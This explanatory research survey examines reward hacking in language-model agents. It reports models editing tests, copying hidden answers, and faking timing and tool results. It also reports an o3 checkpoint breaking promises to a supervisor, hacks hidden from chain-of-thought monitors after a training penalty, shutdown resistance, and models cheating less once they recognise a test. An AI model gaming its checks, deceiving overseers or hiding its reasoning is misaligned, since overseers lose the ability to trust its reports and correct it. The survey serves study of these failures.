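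The public collection, introduced in *SWE-chat*, contains 6,000 sessions from open-source developers, with more than 63,000 prompts in total. Agents might behave differently inside companies, where the code is private and review may be stricter.

### Difficulty, access and instructions

Several models that almost never exploited Thaman's standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that developers' training of their released models suppresses hacking only while the models can still solve the task honestly. The rate also depended on the type of task. When both types were run in chains of five, models exploited the main tasks 8.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.3 per cent for a set of small, simple tasks.

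But harder tasks don't always produce more recorded exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models easy and hard coding problems, each with one incorrect test, and the easy problems were among the settings with the most exploits. This is probably because a model had to pass every test to count as hacking. On a hard problem, a model willing to satisfy the incorrect test might still have failed the correct ones.

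Evaluators can lower the rate by removing opportunities to exploit the grader. Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, which cut exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent. This implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The models solved as many tasks as before. In one case, an agent that had copied answers from a hidden folder solved the task honestly once the folder was removed. But blocking a single route may not stop a more persistent agent. Rogero describes how Qwen's developers blocked certain ways of retrieving solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub during training, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

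Instructions made little difference in METR's 2025 experiment. METR added one of four instructions to a task in which o3 had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, and recorded whether its first response described a plan to hack. As Rogero reports, the results were:

| Added instruction | Share of 20 runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
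| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With only 20 runs per instruction, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 46 to 88 per cent for the lowest rate and 75 to nearly 100 per cent for the highest. On this task, o3 often planned to hack under every instruction, but the experiment doesn't show that asking for the intended method made it do so more often.

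Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success. They told models not to exploit a specific feature of the task, or gave them a way to stop if they couldn't complete it. Both measures substantially reduced exploits but didn't eliminate them. A specific prohibition may work better than a general one, or o3 may have been unusually hard to deter on METR's task. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

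### Reasoning effort and reasoning training

Developers can let a model reason for longer before it acts, which might help it reconsider a shortcut or find one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings, which for some models meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). All six models exploited their graders more often at the high setting, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

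The averages combine opposite effects. With more reasoning, Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Every model had at least one setting in which extra reasoning reduced exploits. The two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as at the high reasoning setting, so hacking did not rise steadily with reasoning.

Reasoning training had a larger effect than reasoning effort. The researchers compared four pairs of models with published weights. In each pair, the second model was the first with further training. In three pairs, this training added reinforcement learning on reasoning to a model that hadn't been trained to reason. In the fourth, from the OLMo family, the first model had already learned to imitate other models' written reasoning. The second model exploited its graders more often in every pair, by 32 per cent for OLMo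 and by 56 to 170 per cent for the others.

These are relative increases, so a model that started at 10 per cent and rose by 170 per cent would end at 27 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings, about four times the original rate, but only 43 per cent in the others. Much of the reinforcement learning had used coding problems, so the models may have learned similar exploits during training. Part of the increase could also come from greater ability, because before reasoning training the models often made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have any chance of hacking.

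Thaman compared two models with the same architecture and initial training: DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned by reinforcement. V3's exploit rate was 0.6 per cent, and R1-Zero's was 13.9 per cent, about 23 times as high. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with R1, a different reasoning model from the same family, and found that R1's rate was 56 per cent higher, or about 1.6 times V3's. Both studies found more exploitation in the reasoning model, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the tasks and the training recipe. Thaman notes that V3 and R1-Zero differ in everything that followed their initial training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

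A model can also learn to hack from examples. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models to exploit graders in tasks where this did minor harm. The rate of successful hacking then rose from 28 to 78 per cent in other tasks where it did serious harm. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which probably helped the behaviour transfer.

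OpenAI trained both o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra with reinforcement learning, yet Astra had the lowest rate of exploiting graders in Gray Swan's tests. Those tests differ too much from METR's to measure the improvement over o3, but Astra's result suggests that reasoning training doesn't always produce the same tendency to exploit graders.

### Whether more capable models hack more

Results are mixed on whether more capable models exploit their graders more often, according to Rogero, who compiled the findings below. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, with Claude models as an exception. Cursor found the same general trend, with GPT models as the exception. On SpecBench, a May 2026 benchmark of long coding projects, more capable models hacked less. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same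 set-up.

Part of the conflict may come from the tasks. A model usually exploits a grader only if it has some reason not to solve the task honestly, finds an exploit, and is willing to use it. If n, f and u are the probabilities of these three steps, each given the previous one, the exploit rate is

n × f × u

Suppose a weak model fails to find an honest solution on 80 per cent of tasks, spots an exploit in 20 per cent of those cases and uses half of the exploits it spots. It then exploits the grader on 8 per cent of tasks. A stronger model also uses half of the exploits it spots, but it spots one in 80 per cent of the cases where it finds no honest solution. If the tasks are easy enough that it fails to find an honest solution on only 5 per cent of them, it exploits the grader on 2 per cent. If they are hard enough that it fails on 80 per cent, it exploits the grader on 32 per cent. Researchers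 using the easier tasks would conclude that capability reduces hacking, and those using the harder tasks would conclude the opposite.

This model is too simple, since agents sometimes take a shortcut when they could have done the work. But it helps explain the increase on ImpossibleBench, where n is always 1 because even stronger agents can't pass without an exploit.

Differences between developers complicate the comparison further. Training a model not to hack lowers u, and a developer that does this may do it most thoroughly for its newest and most capable models. The exceptions for Claude and GPT models would then reflect their training more than their ability. A fairer test would compare models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, on tasks equally hard for each.

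### When a lower rate is misleading

All these rates depend on how well evaluators detect exploits. In 2025, METR found hacks on RE-Bench by inspecting unusually high scores, while on HCAST it had another model read the transcripts. It tested both methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. The score check found three hacks and the monitoring model found four, with two in common, so together they found five.

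If the methods miss cases independently, we can estimate the total number of hacks as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

(3 × 4) / 2 = 6

By this estimate, the two methods together missed one hack, and the monitor alone missed two. These numbers are very small. Subtle hacks are also probably hard to find by either method, which would make the true total higher. METR says its counts may be significant underestimates.

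Thaman checked the automatic classifier by reading 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But with a sample of only 50, exploits could still be present in up to about 7 per cent of unflagged runs, which is more than the 6.5 per cent average implied by the hardening experiment.

Evaluators can often detect more hacks by reading a model's written reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions, even when a weaker model does the reading. METR warned in 2025 that penalising detected hacks could teach models to hack in less visible ways. The same risk may arise if developers penalise any reasoning that mentions a hack.

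Google later reported a case of this, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The model came from a small training run and was not Argon or part of any released model.

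During training, terms associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

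As a rough calculation, suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and that hacks rose by 26 per cent, in line with suspicious features. It would then hack 126 times in the same number of attempts at the end. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught only the discussed hacks would show a 10 per cent drop in hacking, and one that counted hacking terms would show a 61 per cent drop, even though the model was hacking more.

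Thaman's classifier relies on commands, files and outputs, so a model couldn't lower its measured exploit rate just by not mentioning exploits in its reasoning. It could still avoid detection by using an exploit that the classifier's rules don't cover.

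## Whether exploiting a grader shows a proxy goal

Evaluators who catch a model tampering with its tests still don't know which goal best describes its behaviour. The model may have learned to pursue high scores regardless of what users want, which would be a proxy goal. It may also have picked up a narrow habit in training, misread its instructions, or cheated because the task was impossible. Each explanation has defenders, and each implies different behaviour in new situations.

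### Models that know the hack is unwanted

METR argued in 2025 that models such as o3 understood what users wanted and exploited graders anyway. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the grader's running code for the correct answer the grader had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing system, making it seem to finish almost instantly.

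After o3 planned a hack, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. METR contrasts this with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. That agent had no general knowledge of what people wanted from the game, so it couldn't have known that it was hacking. A language model can explain why a hack is undesirable, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its hacking.

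The ten answers are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they show only that o3 could recognise the hack when asked. It may not have used that knowledge while writing the plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR also acknowledges that a model might treat the tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

### Hacking as a learned habit

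Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained on reward need not aim at reward, because reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the robot's processing at that moment mostly concerns rubbish, so training strengthens its routines for finding and binning rubbish. If the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it still has no routine that aims at pressing the button.

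One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded target is the only red object, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that aim to do so.

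In a later essay, Turner distinguishes two behaviours that people call reward hacking. An agent might try to increase the reward number for its own sake, or it might find an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test outputs into its code. Turner says nearly all observed hacks are unintended solutions. In an Anthropic experiment the essay cites, Claude rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

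METR observed that in a task about programming contests, the agent often wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming that they were available. This fits the idea of a learned habit well, because the code earned nothing here but could have earned reward in training if other tasks had left their answers accessible. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that checking only the final answer in training encourages such behaviour. A model that guesses and checks its guesses will do better than one that gives up, and the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. Testing the conjecture would require an experiment that varied the reward during training.

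Turner now considers it more likely than in 2022 that a model will come to aim at reward. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so their early reasoning may already mention it, and training could strengthen that reasoning. But Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a model that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and finishing the task.

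A habit can also count as a goal if a "goal" is a description that predicts behaviour. If a model only ever skips difficult tests, "it skips difficult tests" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants a high score". The second description becomes more useful if the model adapts to whatever a new grader rewards, so researchers need to test the model with a different grader to choose between them.

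### Ambiguous instructions

A model may also do something undesirable because it has misunderstood what people want. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. This looks like scheming, but the agent could have been confused or made a mistake. *Model Incrimination* makes the same point and presents six test environments in which researchers can practise telling such causes apart.

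Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes resisted being shut down in the middle of a task. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences.

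If ambiguity causes a hack, clear instructions should prevent it. Clear instructions stopped the shutdown resistance but had little effect on o3 when METR added them. Ambiguity therefore explains some but not all apparent misbehaviour, and evaluators can often find out whether it explains a particular case by rewriting the prompt.

### Impossible tasks

Impossible tasks may provoke hacks from models that would otherwise work honestly. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for signs of this inside three models. They had each model write stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They call the difference between the model's average internal activity on the bad stories and on the good ones "task badness".

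The researchers then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, with explicit instructions not to modify the tests. In runs where the model eventually cheated, task badness rose over the ten turns beforehand and fell sharply afterwards. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the task-badness pattern from the model's activity reduced its cheating rate from 97 to 39 per cent. The model still identified the tests as impossible, but it tried honest fixes for longer. On another task, adding the pattern raised the rate from 41 to 87 per cent.

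Subtracting a larger amount stopped the cheating altogether, but only because the model could no longer interpret failure properly. In 13 of 20 episodes it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes similar results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A pattern of activity associated with desperation grew stronger after each failed attempt at an impossible coding task, and when researchers strengthened it themselves, the model hacked more. The results of both experiments are possible even if the model feels nothing.

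These results are good evidence that repeated failure can contribute to hacking, but the effect varies. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in those that cheated. Changing task badness made no difference to Gemma-4-31B on a business task where the instructions left it unclear whether copying a competitor's work was allowed. The changes that altered Qwen's behaviour were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a hack, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think natural variation in task badness accounts for only part of the hacking.

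Even if we knew everything that triggers a hack, we still wouldn't know which goal the model is pursuing. A model that tries honest fixes first and edits the tests if those fixes fail resembles the maze network that went to the cheese if it was close and otherwise to the corner. The model's behaviour fits the intended goal on solvable tasks, but it fits the proxy of passing the tests on impossible ones, where the user would want it to report failure.

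### A test for reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking, the proxy goal of doing whatever the grader seems to reward. When the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that pursues the intended goal. They changed what the model believed about its grader to create situations where the two would behave differently.

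They began with matters of coding style that have no right answer. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers write a description of a fictional world in which the grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, and another in which users prefer for-loops.
2. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents describe what the grader or the users prefer, but never show an AI acting on it.
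3. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on both sets of documents.
4. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader wants for-loops and users want comprehensions.
5. They give both copies ordinary coding tasks and record how often each uses comprehensions.

If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the gap is

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

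Suppose the model uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time in the first copy and 30 per cent in the second. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the rates were reversed, the gap would be −50 points and the model would be following users. A model with a general preference for comprehensions might use them 80 per cent of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero. Testing only one copy could not distinguish that preference from following the grader.

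The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code as the user wanted. Training on documents instead makes the preference part of the model's background knowledge before the task starts.

### Why the two authorities must disagree

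In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught models only one authority's preference at a time, and the results were hard to interpret. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts to use them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too and be trying to please users.

The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model learned from the documents that European Union law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and began to use them. The shift in behaviour was about the same whichever authority the documents described. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences solves this problem, because a model that moves towards the grader's choice can't then be doing so to please users.

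To check the test on models with known targets, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right target for all three. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions.

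The test worked less well on the user-pleasing version, whose average result leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and other checks showed that this version had learned its target least well. Their explanation is plausible, and this version's results had moved towards users compared with the original model's. Even so, the test is better at detecting changes in a model than at establishing which authority the model follows overall.

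### Results for o3 and for trained hackers

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training continued, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

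The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other set reversed this. In the test, the model had to use a restricted file-editing tool to finish its work, but could get the permissions it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it.

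| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, so it wasn't following the leadership. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the model described its plan in its reasoning as "explicit deception" before going ahead. This supports METR's claim that a model can recognise a conflict with what people want and still do what the grader rewards. A second test, in which the model could falsify a compliance report, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late one.

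Redwood Research supplied two more models that it had trained on coding tasks with exploitable graders. Both had learned to edit the test files. The next table compares their gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks with that of the original models, in percentage points.

| Model and comparison | Original model | After training to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, grader against users | 29 | 83 |
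| gpt-oss-120b, average over three opposing authorities | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, grader against users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5, average over three opposing authorities | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the tasks measured only coding style, so a learned habit of editing tests would not explain a change in style. The results therefore suggest that training gpt-oss-120b to hack strengthened a broad tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which means that two models can both learn to hack but differ greatly in reward-seeking.

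These findings are compatible with Turner's argument. Turner's reward optimizer would give up the task to obtain reward, and Turner's prediction requires evidence that a model tries to influence the reward signal. The o3 checkpoint broke a promise in order to finish its task, and a preference for the grader's coding style involves no tampering. Reward-seeking in this weaker sense is still a proxy goal, because it earned high reward in training and leads to different behaviour when the grader and the developers disagree.

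### Limits of the test

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run of o3, and other runs could differ. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike the long projects where reward-seeking might do the most harm.

A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that a model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the training repeatedly before the test worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents, especially in complex environments. More capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences.

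Some documents may have been more believable than others, which could favour one authority. But this can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints, since every checkpoint trained on the same documents. The extra training may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly before and after it. The test covers only some authorities, so another influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could matter more than any of them.

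Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of situation. The same model might try to satisfy the grader when it writes code and the user in ordinary conversation.

### Why varied training may not remove it

Varied training works by including situations where pursuing a proxy loses reward, such as CoinRun levels where an agent loses reward by running past the coin. Reward-seeking is harder to penalise this way, because a reward-seeking agent does whatever earns reward.

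Suppose r(x, a) is the reward for action a in situation x, and r̃(x, a) is what the model believes the reward to be. A reward-seeking model chooses the action with the highest r̃. If r̃ equals r, the model earns the maximum reward in every situation. Adding new situations doesn't change this, and regret-based training can't help either, because the model's regret is always zero.

If the model is wrong about what the grader rewards, it will sometimes lose reward. Training might then weaken its reward-seeking, or it might only correct its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training could fail by teaching a model what graders reward without changing what it pursues.

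OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They measured how often o3's written reasoning referred to graders or oversight that the task hadn't mentioned. On an impossible coding task, this happened in 62.1 per cent of samples at the end of capabilities training and 58.3 per cent in the deployed model, after alignment training. In a test where high scores would prevent the model's deployment, the rate rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent.

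But in a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. A model can also reason about a grader without obeying it, so none of these figures measures how often the model seeks reward.

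TheZvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes an Anthropic experiment on a model that had learned to hack. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More diverse safety training was effective. This is encouraging, but good behaviour in tests can't rule out that the model has learned what a wider range of graders reward.

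The argument also doesn't imply that training usually produces reward-seeking. When the grader is correct, a model that pursues the intended goal earns the same reward as a reward-seeking model, and it doesn't have to work out what the grader rewards. In that case, which one training produces again depends on inductive biases. When the grader is flawed, however, reward-seeking earns more, so training favours it.

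### What a hacking rate adds to a count of proxy goals

If a model exploits its grader in 1 of 100 test episodes, that 1% is the share of episodes with an exploit, not the share of agents with a proxy goal, because every episode tested the same agent. That agent may exploit its grader whenever it can and have found a way only once, or it may pursue the intended goal and have misread its instructions once.

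If evaluators tested 100 separately trained models once each and one exploited the grader, that model might be the only one that pursues high scores, or all 100 might exploit the grader in about 1 per cent of their runs. Evaluators would have to test each model repeatedly to tell which is true.

Repeated hacks by one model may not be independent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, in series of ten games. The models could find the hidden solution and remember earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the hack but were much more likely to hack again once they had used it, so ten hacks in one series may reflect a single discovery.

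A low hacking rate doesn't rule out reward-seeking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful hacking remained very rare in o3's training environments while o3's reasoning about graders increased. If few tasks have an exploit that works, a reward-seeking model will usually have to complete tasks as intended to get reward.

A hack is still evidence about a model's goal, but its strength depends on the task and the instructions. Suppose a model that pursues high scores hacks in 50 per cent of runs, and one that pursues the intended goal hacks in 5 per cent, when instructions are clear and the model could solve the task honestly. One hack then multiplies the odds that the model is pursuing the proxy by 10, which would raise a probability of 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. On an impossible task with vague instructions, the rates might be 90 and 60 per cent, so a hack would multiply the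 odds by only 1.5 and raise the same probability to about 27 per cent.

Anyone counting proxy goals should therefore treat each model as one training run, however many times it has hacked, and record whether training rewarded the hacks. Redwood Research's graders rewarded them, so those two models show what a flawed reward can teach, but they don't help estimate how often agents learn a proxy from a correct reward.

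## Which past systems should predict a new one

A company might plan to train a reasoning model to run its software projects, which would include dividing up the work, writing code and telling managers when a feature is finished. The company wants software that does what its customers need, but most of the reward in training will come from automatic tests, so passing tests is an obvious proxy goal. Before the model exists, the managers ask how likely it is to learn that proxy.

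A new model has no record of its own, so forecasters have to use past systems to estimate how often it will pursue the intended goal. They could use agents that learned video games, language models that learned from automatic graders, or the developer's previous model. The rates in these groups differ, and choosing the wrong group could cause a larger error than miscounting within it.

### One model in many classes

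Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when the probability of something depends on how we classify it, as Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). Many people consider the problem fatal to frequentism, which identifies a probability with a rate in some class. Hájek argues that versions of the rival theories also face it, including the theory that a probability is someone's degree of belief. The managers therefore can't escape it by calling their estimate a personal judgement, because they would still need a reason to base that judgement on one class rather than another.

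We can't work out how often agents in two classes at once pursue a proxy from the rate in each class. Suppose a company's new model will learn to code from automatic tests and will come from a particular developer. Of 100 past agents that learned to code from such tests, 40 pursue a proxy, as do 10 of 100 past agents from that developer. Only five agents are in both groups, as the new model will be, and these totals are possible whether all five pursue a proxy or none do.

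The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works well for life insurance, where even a narrow class may contain thousands of people, but with trained agents it soon leaves one or two cases. If a class has a true rate p_c and we observe n independent cases from it, and the new model's own probability is p, the typical error from using the observed rate is

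√((p_c − p)² + p_c(1 − p_c)/n)

The first term measures how much the class differs from the new model, and the second measures luck in a small sample. Suppose p is 25 per cent. A narrow class with a rate of 20 per cent and four cases gives a typical error of about 21 percentage points. A broad class with a rate of 55 per cent and 400 cases gives about 30 points, so the four more relevant cases are more useful than the 400. The managers can't do this calculation because it requires p, which they want to estimate.

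Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The probability that an agent pursues a proxy given automatic tests can then differ from the probability given this developer without contradicting it. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which probability to act on.

### Four candidates

| Class | What it shares with the new model | Independent cases | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
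| Game agents trained from scratch | Learning from reward that may fit two goals | About eight tasks, despite well over a thousand runs | Raises it |
| All deep reinforcement learning agents | Learning from reward | Thousands of agents, but few whose goal anyone has tested | Unclear |
| Language models trained with automatic graders | Pretraining on text, ability to follow instructions, exploitable graders | A few dozen models from far fewer developers, three of them tested for reward-seeking | Raises it |
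| The same developer's previous model | Almost everything | One | Depends on that model |

The game agents give a high estimate of how often agents pursue proxies, partly because researchers designed most of the experiments to show this. Widening the class to all deep reinforcement learning agents adds many ordinary successes but very few usable results, because hardly any of those agents faced a situation where the intended goal and the proxy would lead to different behavior.

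Language models that learned from automatic graders resemble the new model more closely, and reasoning training seems to make such models exploit graders more often. But exploit rates aren't rates of proxy goals, and the models aren't independent cases, because developers reuse data and methods from one model to the next. In Gray Swan's tests, the models with the lowest cheating rates all came from two developers. Someone who knows which developer will train the new model should probably use that information, which leads to the narrowest class, that developer's previous model.

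In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a previous model predicts its successor. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, such as deceiving the user about a tool. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eleven of the 20 categories. Even so, the researchers' much more elaborate method did not predict the new rate better overall than the old rate did.

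However, a previous model's behaviour can't predict a new kind of misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking, and they know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 releases they studied.

Claude Fable 5.2 was also a surprise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative forum post by peralice (2026), describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt opened by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about models that often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test.

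Researchers can partly check which shared features matter. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained 17 language models further on example answers, some of them deliberately bad, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The measurements depended more on which of 32 datasets a model had trained on than on which model it was. This is a reason to group a new model with systems that had similar training, even if another developer built them. But the study used multiple-choice questions and no reinforcement learning, so the finding may not apply to a model that learns from automatic tests.

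### Human evolution as a class of one

People who expect trained agents to pursue proxies often include human evolution among the past systems they predict from, since natural selection favoured leaving descendants and yet many people use contraception. They argue for including it because no other process has yet produced minds that plan years ahead and invent technology. The new model's abilities are closer to a human's than to a maze agent's, although it learned in a way more like the maze agent.

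The main objection to using human evolution as a predictor is that natural selection and training differ too much. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training to selective breeding. A breeder chooses the trait to select for, inspects each generation and can change the criterion if the animals turn out badly, as a developer can between training runs. Human evolution had no overseer who could notice a taste for sugar and penalise it. Natural selection also acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, while gradient descent adjusts the network directly.

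These differences weaken the analogy, but selective breeding isn't entirely reassuring either. A sheepdog with no sheep may try to herd children.

The analogy also covers only part of the managers' question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes the inner alignment problem, a gap between what training rewards and what the network pursues, from the outer alignment problem, a gap between what training rewards and what the programmers intended. Evolution had no programmers, so it can illustrate only the inner problem. If the company's tests reward bad code, its model could learn a proxy because of the outer problem, and human evolution provides no estimate of how often that happens.

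Someone who accepts the analogy between natural selection and training still has only one case, humans. Finding that a single agent pursues a proxy is three times as likely if the true rate is 90 per cent as if it is 30 per cent, so this case is only weak evidence for the higher rate. Adding squirrels and other species would help with some questions, but natural selection produced them all, so they can't settle the dispute over whether it resembles training.

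### What carries over from small agents

The strongest argument against using game agents is that they started with no knowledge of the intended goal. A CoinRun agent began with random weights and couldn't read an instruction to get the coin, so reward was its only information about what the designers wanted. The company's model will have been trained on a great deal of text about software and its users before it receives any reward. By then, something close to the intended goal may be easy for it to learn, which is a reason to lower the estimate.

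But pretraining also makes reward-seeking possible as a proxy. No CoinRun agent could have formed the kind of beliefs about its grader that o3 acted on, and varied training removes reward-seeking less easily than it removes running to the right. The difference between game agents and language models is therefore a good reason to distrust the game agents' rate, but it doesn't show whether that rate is too high or too low for the new model.

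The case for using game agents to predict a new system is that training data can leave the goal ambiguous at any scale. The CoinRun levels, the examples in Gopher's prompt and o3's correctly graded tasks were all consistent with more than one goal, even though Gopher and o3 are larger and have broader knowledge than the CoinRun agents.

In the earlier formula for the overall rate of proxy goals, qp + (1 − q)r, q is the share of set-ups that fail to separate the intended goal from an easy proxy, and p is the chance of a proxy in those set-ups. Recurring ambiguity is evidence that q isn't close to zero for large models. It doesn't give a value for p, which depends on what is easy for a network to learn, and adding one layer was enough to change that in the parentheses experiments. The game experiments give the managers good reason to look for features that never vary in training, but the managers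 shouldn't use the 89 per cent from the yellow-gem maze, or any other percentage from those experiments, to predict the rate for a new system.

Among language models, there is some direct evidence that patterns carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. Chen and colleagues fitted a forecaster to their 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets that were also new to it. For each combination of model, dataset and misbehaviour, it estimated the probability that training would make the misbehaviour significantly more common. It used four inputs:

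- how often that misbehaviour had increased in the weaker models
- how strongly the dataset encouraged it, as rated by a language model
- how strongly the dataset encouraged any of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour
- how often the target model already misbehaved in that way before training

The forecaster correctly ranked a combination where the misbehaviour increased above one where it did not about 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did about as well as guessing when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast.

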